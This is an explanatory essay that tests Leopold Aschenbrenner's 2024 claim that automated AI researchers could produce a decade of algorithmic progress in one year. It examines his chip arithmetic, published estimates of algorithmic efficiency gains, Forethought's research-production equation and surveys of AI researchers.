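# Could automated AI researchers produce a decade of algorithmic progress in one year?

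## What does the 2024 essay claim, and by what steps?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical burst of progress in artificial intelligence (AI), in which AI systems take over the research that improves AI. The mathematician I. J. Good described the idea in 1965. He reasoned that a machine better than people at every intellectual task would also be better at designing machines, and so could design a better machine than itself.

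In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner published numerical estimates for the idea in an essay, *Situational Awareness: The Decade Ahead*. In its second chapter, *From AGI to Superintelligence*, he argues that once AI can do the job of an AI researcher, a vast automated workforce could make ten years of improvement in AI methods in one year or less. He uses AGI (artificial general intelligence) to mean a system that can fully do the work of an AI researcher or engineer. Superintelligence means a system far smarter than any person.

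Aschenbrenner researched economic growth at Oxford and Columbia, worked at OpenAI on the team that studied how to control AI smarter than people, and then founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his biography on a seminar page, Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *Leopold Aschenbrenner* (2024). He therefore has a financial stake in the forecast, and he has kept to it. Dina (2026), in *Aschenbrenner investor letter sees ‘full-on superintelligence in 2028’*, reports that he told investors in his latest letter, just after his fund lost 65% in a quarter, that he expects superintelligence in 2028.

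### Orders of magnitude and effective compute

Aschenbrenner counts progress in orders of magnitude, or OOMs. One OOM is a factor of ten, and half an OOM is roughly a factor of three. Multiplying factors means adding their OOMs, so a steady 0.5 OOMs a year comes to 5 OOMs, or a factor of 100,000, in ten years.

His opening chapter, *From GPT-4 to AGI*, traces AI progress to three sources. One is physical compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model. Another is algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little calculation a model needs to reach a given level of performance. A training method that gets the same result with a tenth of the calculation raises efficiency by 1 OOM. Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency, so a company that uses 100 times more physical compute and methods that are ten times more efficient raises its effective compute by 3 OOMs.

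The remaining source is what Aschenbrenner calls "unhobbling", which means removing an obvious handicap that keeps a trained model from using abilities it already has. For example, a developer can let a model reason step by step before it answers, or give it a web browser and a way to run code. On a set of tasks from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, GPT-4's score rose from 5% for the raw model to 20% for the version OpenAI released, and then to nearly 40% with better fine-tuning and tools, all on the same underlying model. But gains from unhobbling are hard to convert into OOMs, and Aschenbrenner leaves them out of his 0.5 OOMs a year.

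### The chain of claims

The argument for a decade in a year then has five links:

1. By about 2027, AI can do the work of a top AI researcher.
2. The chips in service by then can run the equivalent of about 100 million such researchers.
3. Research effort at a leading lab, which in 2024 came from a few hundred people, rises about a millionfold.
4. Algorithmic progress runs ten times faster.
5. Ten years of progress at 0.5 OOMs a year take one year, which yields 5 OOMs.

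Aschenbrenner reaches the 2027 date by extending a trend. He expected effective compute to grow by another 3 to 6 orders of magnitude in the four years after GPT-4, with 5 as his best guess, and inferred that another jump as big as the last would take models from the level of a bright high-school student to that of an expert. He grants that the error bars are large. He also thinks AI research is easier to automate than most science because researchers can do the whole job on a computer. They read the literature, think of an idea, code an experiment, interpret the result, and start again. Some of the last decade's big advances were also simple. Residual connections, for example, which are now standard in neural networks, add a layer's input to its output.

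### Where the 100 million comes from

The figure rests on a footnote. Suppose tens of millions of GPUs (the chips that train and run AI models), counted in units of Nvidia's A100, and suppose an A100 costs about $1 an hour. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model of the time, cost about $0.03 per 1,000 tokens. A token is a fragment of text, about three-quarters of a word, so a dollar bought about 33,000 of them. With 30 million GPUs:

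30 million GPUs × $1 per GPU-hour × 33,000 tokens per dollar ≈ 1 trillion tokens per hour

Aschenbrenner assumes that a person thinks at about 100 tokens a minute, or 6,000 an hour. Dividing the chips' total output of about one trillion tokens an hour by 6,000 gives 167 million, which he rounds to 200 million human-equivalents working day and night. Reserving half the chips for experiments leaves 100 million.

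This applies a 2024 price to a 2027 model, so it only works if the best available model's price per token stays about the same as models get much bigger. Aschenbrenner relies on the Chinchilla scaling laws, a rule for how large a model to train with a given amount of compute. Under that rule, a model's size, and so its running cost, grows with the square root of effective training compute. Four OOMs more effective compute would then mean two OOMs more cost per token. But on his numbers, about half of the four OOMs come from better algorithms, and if those savings carry over from training a model to running it, they would cancel the increase. He offers this as a ballpark argument, and points out that GPT-4 in 2024 cost less to use than GPT-3 had at its launch.

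The chip count has held up well. The research group Epoch AI estimates in *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) that OpenAI alone had the equivalent of about 1.7 million H100s, a later Nvidia chip, at the end of 2025, and that this stock was growing about fourfold a year. An A100 is worth roughly a quarter of an H100 by the definitions in AI 2027's *Compute Forecast*, so OpenAI had the equivalent of about 7 million A100s at the end of 2025 and would have about 27 million a year later if the growth continued. These totals include the chips that serve OpenAI's customers, though, while Aschenbrenner's footnote leaves none for customers.

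The shakier number is the 6,000 tokens that stand for an hour of human work. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* makes a similar estimate for 2025. It puts OpenAI's output at about 19 trillion tokens a day, already close to the 24 trillion in Aschenbrenner's footnotes, but arrives at only 7 million digital workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to 300 million. Even those could do only the tasks that AI could already manage. Much of the gap comes from how many tokens each estimate counts as an hour of human work. Epoch AI used a human thinking speed of 380 words a minute, about five times Aschenbrenner's, and averaged that with the 100,000 to a million tokens that GPT-5 used on software tasks that take a person an hour.

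Putting those rates into Aschenbrenner's own trillion tokens an hour gives:

| Tokens per hour of human work | Basis | Human-equivalents, all chips | Human-equivalents, half the chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6,000 | Aschenbrenner's 100 tokens a minute | 167 million | 83 million |
| 30,000 | 380 words a minute | 33 million | 16 million |
| 100,000 to 1 million | GPT-5 on hour-long software tasks | 1 to 10 million | 0.5 to 5 million |

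So the workforce could easily be 20 to 200 times smaller than he says. The "millionfold" figure is also imprecise. A hundred million researchers is several hundred thousand times as many as a few hundred, and the ratio reaches a million only if one also counts that software works 168 hours a week and people about 40. I doubt this defeats the argument, because even the lowest figure in the table is at least a thousand times the 2024 staff of a leading lab, and under a common modelling assumption a hundredfold increase in effort is enough to make progress ten times faster.

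Aschenbrenner also argues that automated researchers would have advantages beyond their numbers. A company could onboard one and copy it, instead of training and onboarding each human recruit. The copies could read every machine-learning paper ever written, share what they learn, and spend the equivalent of decades checking a single piece of code for bugs. He asks the reader to picture 100 million copies of Alec Radford, an OpenAI researcher behind many of the field's most important advances, rather than 100 million interns.

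### Trading copies for speed

A lab could run fewer, faster copies of a model instead of as many as its chips allow. Aschenbrenner takes his estimate of how much speed this gains from *What will GPT 2030 look like*, a forecast by the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt. For any factor k, the chips that run k³ copies can instead run one copy that is k² times faster. Total output falls because the operator gains speed by spreading the model over many more chips, each of which does less useful work. *How fast can we perform a forward pass* analyses this trade-off in detail.

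With k = 5, the chips that ran 125 copies now run a single copy 25 times faster. If the model already worked at 5 times human speed, it now works at 125 times human speed, and a day's thinking takes under 12 minutes. Total work falls fivefold, because the single copy does the work of only 25 of the original 125. Steinhardt expects the method to work for speed-ups of at least 100-fold, well above the 25-fold in this example.

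From this Aschenbrenner gets about 1 million automated researchers at about 100 times human speed. His own figures imply somewhat fewer. Dividing 100 million by 125 gives about 1 million, but the 100 million in his footnote are human-equivalents, not separate copies running at 5 times human speed. At that speed, they amount to 20 million copies, and dividing those by 125 gives about 160,000 copies at 100 times human speed. That is still a very large research staff, and each member would do a year's work in about three days.

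Aschenbrenner expects a bigger gain in speed from better software. Gemini 1.5 Flash, a Google model from 2024, ran about ten times faster than the original GPT-4 had a year earlier and scored about as well on reasoning tests. He argues that if a few hundred people could find that gain in a year, automated researchers would find similar ones very quickly, and a lab would soon have 100 million automated researchers working at 100 times human speed. Taken literally, that workforce would do the work of 10 billion people, a hundred times more than the chip arithmetic supports, so the claim depends on a hundredfold software gain arriving first.

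### From a millionfold effort to 5 OOMs

Aschenbrenner's tenfold pace is a cautious guess at how much faster progress would be after allowing for bottlenecks, and he doesn't derive it from the millionfold increase in research effort. He calls it conservative if anything. In *Situational Awareness Summarized*, a blogger who accepts the basic idea of rapid progress asks why so many fast researchers would hit just enough obstacles to limit the speedup to a factor of ten, instead of making a century or a millennium of progress.

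Aschenbrenner takes the current rate of algorithmic progress to be 0.5 orders of magnitude (OOMs) a year, based on estimates for image recognition and language models. At ten times that pace, one year would bring a decade of progress, or 5 OOMs. He writes "5+" because gains from unhobbling would be additional.

He compares 5 OOMs to the step from GPT-2 to GPT-4, two OpenAI language models released in 2019 and 2023. GPT-2 could barely count to five, while GPT-4 beat the vast majority of high-school students on standard exams. He likens the models to a preschooler and a smart high-schooler, an analogy he calls highly imperfect. An intelligence explosion would add a jump of that size to systems that already matched expert researchers.

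But the two jumps would come from different sources. Aschenbrenner estimates that the jump from GPT-2 to GPT-4 took 4.5 to 6 OOMs of effective compute, of which only 1 to 2 came from better algorithms. The rest came from hardware, as GPT-4's training used roughly 3,000 to 10,000 times as much raw compute as GPT-2's. In the explosion, algorithms would have to supply all 5 OOMs. Whether that would produce the same leap in ability depends on algorithmic gains being as good as extra hardware, which the term "effective compute" assumes.

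Aschenbrenner does not predict an explosion overnight. A million times more research effort will not make research a million times faster, he writes, because the automated researchers would still have to share a limited supply of chips for their experiments. His main expectation is about a year between full automation of AI research and vastly superhuman systems, with a few months or a few years also possible. He names five bottlenecks that could slow things down:

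- Research ideas need testing, and a larger workforce brings no extra compute for experiments (he considers this the most important of the five).
- If AI automates 70% of a researcher's job, the other 30% soon sets the pace, and the last tenth may be especially hard to automate.
- Another 5 OOMs of algorithmic efficiency may be fundamentally impossible.
- Ideas get harder to find, so the enormous new workforce may do no more than keep progress at its present rate.
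- Even if progress does leap ahead at first, diminishing returns may make the explosion fizzle out quickly.

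## How fast is algorithmic progress without automated researchers?

Any error in Aschenbrenner's baseline of 0.5 OOMs a year produces a proportional error in his estimate of a decade's progress. Estimates published since 2020 range from about 0.2 to more than 1 OOM a year. They differ partly because the data are poor and partly because researchers measured different things.

### Holding performance fixed

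AI papers usually report progress as a higher score on a test. These scores are hard to turn into a rate of algorithmic progress, because a score can rise when the method improves or when the developer uses more compute. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) avoided this problem by fixing the score and measuring the compute needed to reach it.

Hernandez and Brown used AlexNet, the 2012 neural network that set off the current wave of interest in the field, as their baseline. AlexNet put the right label among its five best guesses for 79.1% of the pictures in ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition. They retrained later networks, mostly from open-source code, and counted the arithmetic operations each one needed to reach the same accuracy. The best network of 2019 needed 44 times fewer than AlexNet, because it made 22 times fewer passes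 through the training pictures and each pass took half as many operations. Efficiency had doubled about every 16 months, or 0.23 OOMs a year.

Even this fairly clean measurement depends on small choices. AlexNet had almost reached its final accuracy after 62 of its 90 training passes, and stopping there would have cut the measured gain from 44-fold to 30-fold. Hernandez and Brown also thought that new capabilities were probably a larger part of progress than the compute savings they could measure, since there is no saving to measure on a task the old network couldn't do with any amount of compute.

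Erdil and Besiroglu (2022) also studied image recognition, but they fitted a statistical model to published results instead of retraining models. This let them separate the effects of compute, data and algorithms. They found that the compute needed for a given performance halved every 9 months, a rate of 0.40 OOMs a year and nearly twice the earlier estimate.

### Where half an OOM a year comes from

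The best-known estimate for language models uses the same statistical approach. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered test results for more than 400 models published between 2012 and 2023, of which about 230 came with enough information to use. The score is the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text. Their starting point is a scaling law, which in the simplified form they mostly used is:

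loss = A / N^α + B / D^β

Here N is the number of parameters (the model's adjustable numbers), D is the amount of training text, and the other letters are constants fitted to the data. Bigger models and more text both lower the loss. To represent better algorithms, Ho and colleagues let N and D count for more each year, as if the developer had a larger model and more text than it did. Training takes about 6 × N × D operations, so multiplying the yearly growth factors of effective N and effective D gives the growth in effective compute from algorithms alone.

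On this method the compute needed for a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval from 4.5 to 14.3 months. The conversion to OOMs is short, since each doubling of efficiency is worth 0.301 OOMs:

12 months ÷ 8.4 months × 0.301 ≈ 0.43 OOMs a year

People often quote the result as a threefold gain each year, or 0.48 OOMs, with an interval of 0.25 to 0.80. Aschenbrenner's 0.5 is a fair, if slightly generous, rounding. Extrapolated from 2014 to 2023, the trend gives a 22,000-fold gain, or 4.3 OOMs. This is roughly the "5 OOMs in the last decade" that Situational Awareness cites in arguing that another five should be possible.

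But nobody has observed a 22,000-fold gain directly. Ho and colleagues found no gain as large as 10,000-fold between any models in their data, and warned that some recent methods might bring little or no benefit to much smaller models. Their estimate covers only pretraining, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. It also combines gains from better training text with gains from better methods, because the fit can't separate them. Developers adopted new algorithms while they were scaling up, which makes it hard to say how much algorithms and scale each contributed.

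Whitfill's *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress* (2025) shows that the 2024 model's estimate could be far off because the model assumes every developer has equally good algorithms at any given date. In reality, some developers are ahead, and this affects how much data and compute they choose to use. If developers with better algorithms use less data, the fit understates the value of data and overstates algorithmic progress. If they use more, the errors are reversed. In Whitfill's simulations, a true rate of 45% a year produced estimates from 16.5% to 93% under moderate correlations in either direction.

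Whitfill also roughly estimated the size of the error. Controlled experiments put the exponent on data, β, at around 0.37, while Ho and colleagues' fit gave about 0.04. Taken at face value, this gap implies that Ho and colleagues overstated the rate ninefold and that the true rate is about 0.05 OOMs a year. He calls this a first pass, because the two exponents could differ for many other reasons. A ninefold correction looks too large, because it would leave only about a threefold gain over nine years, and researchers who train old and new methods side by side find much more.

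### Gains that appear only with more compute

Two changes may account for most of the progress in language models up to 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) trained small models with and without individual innovations to measure the effect of each. Most made training less than twice as efficient. Together, the tested changes made training 7.9 times more efficient than with an LSTM, the kind of network that dominated language modelling before 2017. Multiplying the separate gains would give a 21.7-fold improvement, so the gains partly overlap.

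They then trained networks of different sizes, and the picture changed. The Transformer, the design that replaced the LSTM, pulled further ahead as compute grew. At the amounts of compute typical of 2017 its advantage was about 77-fold. Extended to 2023 amounts, the advantage over the LSTM reached 352-fold even for a Transformer scaled by the rules of 2020. Those rules, from a paper by Kaplan and others, gave models too little text for their size. Developers corrected this in 2022 with the Chinchilla scaling laws, which added another factor of 3.7 at 2023 scale. All the other innovations came to a factor of 2.6:

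352 × 3.7 × 2.6 ≈ 3,400

Gundlach and colleagues put total algorithmic progress at 3,360-fold, or 2.1-fold a year (0.32 orders of magnitude). On a logarithmic scale, the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction account for 88% of the total.

This matters for the intelligence explosion because a gain that grows with compute looks like continuing invention even when nobody is inventing anything. Byrnes (2026), in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, imagines a world that adopts the Transformer in 2018 and then only scales it up. If its advantage over the LSTM is ten times larger by 2025, the usual method would count that as a further tenfold algorithmic gain, though the algorithm hasn't changed. Whether any progress is measured can also depend on the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever-larger models that all use mixture-of-experts, a design in which only part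 of the network works on each token. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to an LSTM, but doesn't grow at all relative to an ordinary Transformer, where it stays at a constant factor of two.

Aschenbrenner's automated researchers would have to find their 5 OOMs within about a year, with much the same chips. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) illustrates the difficulty with two simple models. The first is the usual assumption behind effective compute, capability = A × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. In the second, an extreme alternative, raising A helps only while T is larger than A. A sudden leap in algorithms would then be mostly unusable until the developer had enough compute to exploit it.

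It is uncertain how close reality is to that extreme. Gundlach and colleagues ran experiments on models with at most 29 million parameters, and the LSTM results come from runs of under 10^17 operations, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* points out. Applying the results at 2023 scale means extrapolating over about five orders of magnitude. A better-tuned LSTM could also narrow the gap. The claim that some gains depend on scale is better supported than the 88% figure, because there are similar observations from elsewhere. In image recognition, *Revisiting algorithmic progress* mentions that techniques for large models often do worse than older methods when scaled down.

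The final training run of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, took about 2.8 million GPU-hours, while Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 30.8 million on more powerful chips. Better methods can therefore substitute for a lot of hardware. But Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* concludes that the most valuable innovations in DeepSeek-V3 work best at large scale.

### Better text, rather than better algorithms

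Another part of the measured gain comes from training data. In *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, Patel and Han (2026) chose a published training recipe and a public text dataset to represent each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of recipes and datasets. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. Switching from the 2019 dataset to the 2025 one cut the compute needed to reach a given score 12-fold, while switching from the GPT-2 recipe to the one for OLMo-2, an open model, cut it 3.7-fold.

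With both changes at once, the gain was 1.57 times a year, or 0.20 OOMs. Over six years that compounds to about 15-fold, much less than the 44-fold that multiplying 12 by 3.7 would give. Patel and Han expected a result below Ho and colleagues' threefold a year. Their largest runs used 10^19 operations, too few to show gains that need scale, and they left out synthetic text (text that AI models write for training) and new material from human experts. They also doubt that data matters as much for big models, which have room to absorb mediocre text. They think better recipes mainly kept enormous training runs from breaking down, a benefit that measuring compute savings at small scale misses.

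The blogger Beren Millidge had already argued in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that most algorithmic progress comes from better training data, pointing to the effort companies put into filtering, writing and buying it. He did see signs of a shift by the middle of 2025, including the reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) behind recent models, new kinds of attention mechanism and a new optimiser, the procedure that adjusts a model's parameters during training. But he thinks better data helped make the reinforcement learning possible.

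Byrnes offers a check based on a single pair of models. OpenAI spent about $43,000 on training GPT-2 in 2019. Seven years later, the open-source project nanochat matched it on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests for $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes guesses that cheaper hardware explains a factor of 6, better data 8, better learning algorithms 5, and tuning the software to the chips 2.5. Excluding hardware, the gain is 100-fold in seven years, or 0.29 OOMs a year. He chose the factors to fit the total and says he is no expert, so the split is only suggestive. The total is more solid, and it is well within the range of the other small-scale results.

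The essay's argument can hold even if data plays a large role. Patel and Han cite the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's remark that automated researchers could choose better text by training on one selection after another and keeping what works. But most of the datasets in their experiment are better selections from the same web scrape, and the gains from selection are limited.

### Why recent models suggest a faster rate

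Estimates from the newest models are much higher. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) covers models from 2023 to 2025 and includes post-training, the stage after pretraining when developers teach a model to reason, follow instructions and use tools. For each level of ability, it fits a trend line to the models that reached that level with less compute than any earlier model. The compute required falls 16-fold a year on the median line and 60-fold on a weighted average of the lines. Combining this with earlier work, the paper forecasts a fall of about 20-fold over the next year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

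A commenter on *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* objected that the result depends on two models, Llama 3.1-405B and Grok 3, whose developers used a great deal of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so almost any successor would look like a breakthrough. This can't be the whole explanation, because the compute needed still falls by a factor of 16 to 26 per year at several levels of ability where neither model appears.

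A better reason for caution is that these rates measure catch-up. The compute needed to copy an ability falls quickly once a stronger model exists, because a developer can train a small model on the output of the stronger one, called the teacher. This technique is known as distillation. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of its teacher's abilities with 3% of the training compute. The usual estimates leave out the compute used to train the teacher. An intelligence explosion requires progress beyond the best existing model, where there is no teacher, so a catch-up rate probably overstates the rate of frontier progress that Aschenbrenner's argument depends on.

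Epoch AI reviewed the literature in early 2026. Central estimates of progress in pretraining, with some post-training mixed in, mostly fell between 3 and 20 times a year, with error bars from about 1.1 to 300. The reviewer, who worked on the 2024 language-model study, now guesses that software progress across all of training is about 10 times a year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 50, though he says his guess could change from day to day. One reason for doubt is his comparison of GPT-2 with DeepSeek-V3. The models came out almost six years apart, so a tenfold yearly gain would make DeepSeek-V3's methods about a million times more efficient, yet the two designs are not very different.

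Better data and gains that grow with compute could close part of that gap, though he isn't convinced that the numbers add up. Scale can't explain all of the progress, since models kept improving over the preceding year with little growth in training compute.

### Hendrycks's objection

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, objected soon after the essay came out that Aschenbrenner overestimates how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. He argued that there is no reason to expect an explosion at the actual rate. The later estimates support him if algorithmic progress is defined narrowly and contradict him if it is defined broadly.

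| Estimate | What it covers | Gain per year | OOMs per year | OOMs in ten years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Image recognition, 2012–2019 | 1.7× | 0.23 | 2.3 |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Image recognition, statistical fit | 2.5× | 0.40 | 4.0 |
| Ho and colleagues | Pretraining of language models, 2012–2023 | 2.7× | 0.43 | 4.3 |
| Gundlach and colleagues | The same period, rebuilt from known innovations | 2.1× | 0.32 | 3.2 |
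| Patel and Han | Text and recipes for small models, 2019–2025 | 1.57× | 0.20 | 2.0 |
| Epoch AI | All training, best guess in early 2026 | 10× | 1.0 | 10 |
| MIRI | Catching up with existing models, best guess | 20× | 1.3 | 13 |

The ten-year column extends each annual rate over a decade. Every estimate confined to pretraining or image recognition is below 0.5 OOMs a year, which gives 2 to 4 OOMs over a decade instead of 5. The total is smaller still if we also exclude gains from better text and gains that merely grew with compute. Byrnes thinks changes to the core learning algorithm, other than the Transformer itself, have brought less than a tenfold gain since 2018.

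But an automated workforce would work on data, reinforcement learning and the tools around the model as well as the core algorithm. Aschenbrenner counts some of the gains from these other areas separately, as unhobbling. If software progress includes all of this work, 0.5 OOMs a year is more likely too low than too high. Most of the estimates also end before the acceleration that evaluators measured inside AI companies in 2026.

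Hendrycks's inference from the rate to an intelligence explosion is weaker. A tenfold speed-up would compress ten years of progress into one whatever the starting pace. If the starting pace were slower, that year would bring less progress, such as 2.3 OOMs at the 2020 estimate for image recognition. Whether progress would then keep accelerating depends on how much extra research labour it took to sustain the old pace, which can't be determined from the rate alone.

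### What counts as a decade

Several forecasts of the explosion use the same words as Aschenbrenner's essay for a different quantity. His decade is ten years of algorithmic progress alone. In the main example, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025) by the research group Forethought, a year of AI progress includes both more compute and better software. Effective compute has grown about tenfold a year, or 1 OOM, and Forethought attributes half of that to software. "Ten years of progress in one year" therefore means 10 OOMs, all of which would have to come from software if the stock of chips stayed constant.

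| Phrase | OOMs from software | Years of software progress at 0.5 OOMs a year | Forethought's years of total progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| One year of algorithmic progress (essay) | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 |
| "3 years in 1" (Forethought) | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| A decade in a year (essay) | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| "10 years in 1" (Forethought) | 10 | 20 | 10 |

So a reader who wants Forethought's odds for the essay's claim should look at five of its years, not ten.

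The match isn't exact, because Forethought's "software" includes data, fine-tuning and tools, much of which the essay would count as unhobbling and add to its 5 OOMs. Forethought's simulation also starts from a recent software doubling time of three months, or 1.2 OOMs a year. That is more than twice the 0.5 OOMs a year implied by Forethought's statement that software supplies half of a tenfold yearly gain. The faster rate is close to Epoch AI's best guess for all of training, and the slower one to Ho and colleagues' estimate for pretraining.

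## How much faster does research go with a hundred times more researchers?

Aschenbrenner gives no formula for getting from a millionfold rise in research effort to a tenfold rise in the pace of progress, but economists have one. It goes back to a 1995 paper by Charles Jones, which gave rise to a theory called semi-endogenous growth. In Jones's account, each improvement in technology makes the next one harder to find, so progress stays steady only while the amount of research keeps growing. Forecasters of an intelligence explosion have applied his equation to AI software.

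### The equation and its exponents

Forethought writes the equation in two parts:

S' = a · R^λ · S^(1−β)

R = L^α · C^(1−α)

S is the level of software, S' is the speed at which it improves, and a is a constant that sets the scale. R is the total research input. It combines research labour, L, with experiment compute, C, which is the computation that researchers use to test ideas. The exponents have these meanings:

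- α (alpha) is the weight on labour as against compute. Forethought sets it at 0.5, so doubling the labour while the chips stay the same multiplies the research input by 2^0.5, or 1.41.
- λ (lambda) measures how well research works in parallel. If λ were 1, twice the research input would bring twice the progress. Forethought uses 0.6, at which twice the input brings 1.52 times the progress.
- β (beta) measures how much harder software gets to improve as it gets better. Forethought's median is 0.25.

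S' is an absolute speed, whereas 0.5 OOMs a year is a proportional rate. Dividing by S converts one into the other:

S' / S = a · L^(λα) · C^(λ(1−α)) · S^(−β)

Now suppose automated researchers multiply a lab's research labour by M overnight. The lab has the same chips and the same software the next morning, so C and S cancel when we compare the two days. That leaves

new pace ÷ old pace = M^(λα) = M^p

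The immediate speedup from a given increase in researchers depends only on the labour exponent, p = λα, while β largely determines what happens afterwards. With Forethought's values, p = 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, so doubling a lab's research staff makes its research 2^0.3 ≈ 1.23 times as fast.

λ could be below 1 because researchers duplicate each other's work, which economists call the "stepping on toes" effect. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, contrasts research with manufacturing. A second identical factory doubles output, but a second team that writes the same paper adds almost nothing. Extra researchers help only if the lab can split the work into different useful pieces, do them at the same time and combine the results. Some steps also have to wait for earlier ones, however many researchers are available.

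The equation multiplies labour by compute, so enough extra labour can always make up for a fixed stock of chips. Everything in this section depends on that assumption, which economists dispute.

### From headcount to pace

The table applies M^p to several workforces. Forethought's range for p runs from 0.15 to 0.6.

| Labour exponent p | Pace with 100 times the labour | Pace with 1,000 times | Pace with 1 million times | Labour needed for ten times the pace |
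|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 (Forethought's low end) | 2.0× | 2.8× | 7.9× | 4.6 million times |
| 0.167 (implied by the essay) | 2.2× | 3.2× | 10× | 1 million times |
| 0.3 (Forethought's median) | 4.0× | 7.9× | 63× | 2,150 times |
| 0.5 | 10× | 32× | 1,000× | 100 times |
| 0.6 (Forethought's high end) | 16× | 63× | 4,000× | 46 times |

A hundred times more researchers therefore make research ten times as fast only if p is 0.5. That value requires giving labour and compute equal weight and assuming that researchers lose no productivity by working in parallel. With Forethought's figure for that loss, a hundred times more researchers make research about four times as fast, and making it ten times as fast takes about 2,150 times the labour.

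The tenfold speedup in Situational Awareness requires much less from each researcher. If a millionfold increase in research effort makes progress ten times faster, p is only 1/6. That is near the bottom of Forethought's range, so Aschenbrenner has some reason to call his figure conservative. At p = 0.3, the same increase would make progress 63 times faster.

But his workforce may be far smaller than he thinks. The lowest estimate from his chip arithmetic is about 500,000 human-equivalents, or 1,700 times a 2024 staff of 300. At the median exponent, p = 0.3, that gives 9 times the pace, so the tenfold claim roughly holds, but with no margin.

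Labs have also grown since 2024. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter and colleagues, 2026) estimates that one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of at least millions of top researchers, once AI reaches expert level at roughly today's running costs. The paper compares this with the thousands of researchers that such companies now employ. That is about a thousandfold increase, which would make research about 8 times faster at p = 0.3. The speedup is relative to today's pace, which is already faster than the pace of 2024.

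### Faster researchers are worth more than extra ones

Instead of adding more automated researchers, a lab can run each one faster, which avoids duplicated work and waiting for colleagues. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, by Ryan Greenblatt, defines serial and parallel labour acceleration by what a company would accept in exchange for its AI tools. A serial acceleration of 4 means the company would be just as happy without AI if all its staff worked four times faster. A parallel acceleration of 4 means it would be just as happy without AI if it had four times as many people of the same skill and knowledge. Greenblatt considers parallel acceleration much less useful.

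Forethought puts the distinction into its equation by applying λ only to the number of researchers:

effective labour = speed × (number of researchers)^λ

Its standard scenario replaces each human researcher with 30 equally capable AI copies, each thinking 30 times as fast, which makes 900 times the labour. The copies and the speed then contribute separately:

30 times as many researchers: 30^(0.5 × 0.6) ≈ 2.8 times the pace

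30 times the speed: 30^0.5 ≈ 5.5 times the pace

together: 2.8 × 5.5 ≈ 15 times the pace

The same 900-fold increase in labour makes progress 7.7 times faster if it comes entirely from extra copies, and 30 times faster if it comes entirely from speed. A hundredfold increase makes progress 4 times faster through copies and 10 times faster through speed. So on Forethought's values, the square-root rule, in which a hundredfold increase in labour makes progress ten times faster, holds for a staff that thinks a hundred times faster but not for one that is a hundred times larger.

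Labs would probably gain only a little by trading copies for speed. Steinhardt's rule swaps k³ copies for one copy k² times as fast. In Forethought's equation, the gain in speed multiplies the pace of research by k^(2α), and the loss of copies divides it by k^(3αλ). With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.6, the net effect is k^0.1, so the pace rises by only 17% for k = 5. If parallel work is less productive and λ is 0.4, the pace rises by 90%. The trade breaks even at λ = 2/3 and slows research when λ is higher. The essay's million very fast researchers would therefore be somewhat better than its hundred million slower ones, but the choice between them matters much less than the jump from a few hundred people to either.

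If a software improvement made every copy faster without reducing the number of copies, research would speed up by the full square root of that gain. Copies that ran ten times faster would make research about three times faster.

### What researchers expect

Forethought says it knows of no good evidence on the exponent λ, and it sets the exponent α to 0.5 on the assumption that labour accounts for half of software progress. The obvious way to check these values is to ask people who do the research.

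In March 2024, interviewers asked five current or former researchers at leading AI companies about the scenario of 30 AI copies working at 30 times human speed. The researchers were asked to assume that the supply of compute would keep growing at its usual rate and that the copies would not use any of it. Forethought's *Could Advanced AI Accelerate the Pace of AI Progress?* (2025) lists their answers.

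| Researcher | Progress that would normally take... | ...would take | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 years | 2 years | 1.5× |
| 1 | 10 years | 4 to 5 years | 2× to 2.5× |
| 2 | 5 years | 18 months | 3.3× |
| 3 | 60 years | 3 years | 20× |
| 4 | 3 years | 0.3 years | 10× |
| 4 | 10 years | 3 to 4 years | 2.5× to 3.3× |
| 5 | 3 years | 1 year | 3× |
| 5 | 10 years | 1 to 2 years | 5× to 10× |

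Their overall estimates range from about 2 to 20 times, with a geometric mean of 5. Only researcher 3 clearly expected more than a decade of total progress in a year. Researcher 4 expected a fast start and then a slowdown, while researcher 5 expected the gain to grow with time.

Most of them said the main limit would be how long experiments take to run. One said experiments were already waiting for compute. Another doubted that labs could divide the work among so many copies, and described human organisations where "this whole pace of development actually slows down the more engineers you add".

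These figures cover all AI progress, but extra labour speeds up only the software part. If software accounts for half of progress, a fivefold overall pace requires software to improve about nine times faster, because the average of 9 and 1 is 5. Forethought doubles the fivefold figure and gets 10. Both results are close to the 15 from Forethought's equation and to Aschenbrenner's tenfold, but they come from a 900-fold increase in labour, half of which (on a log scale) is extra speed.

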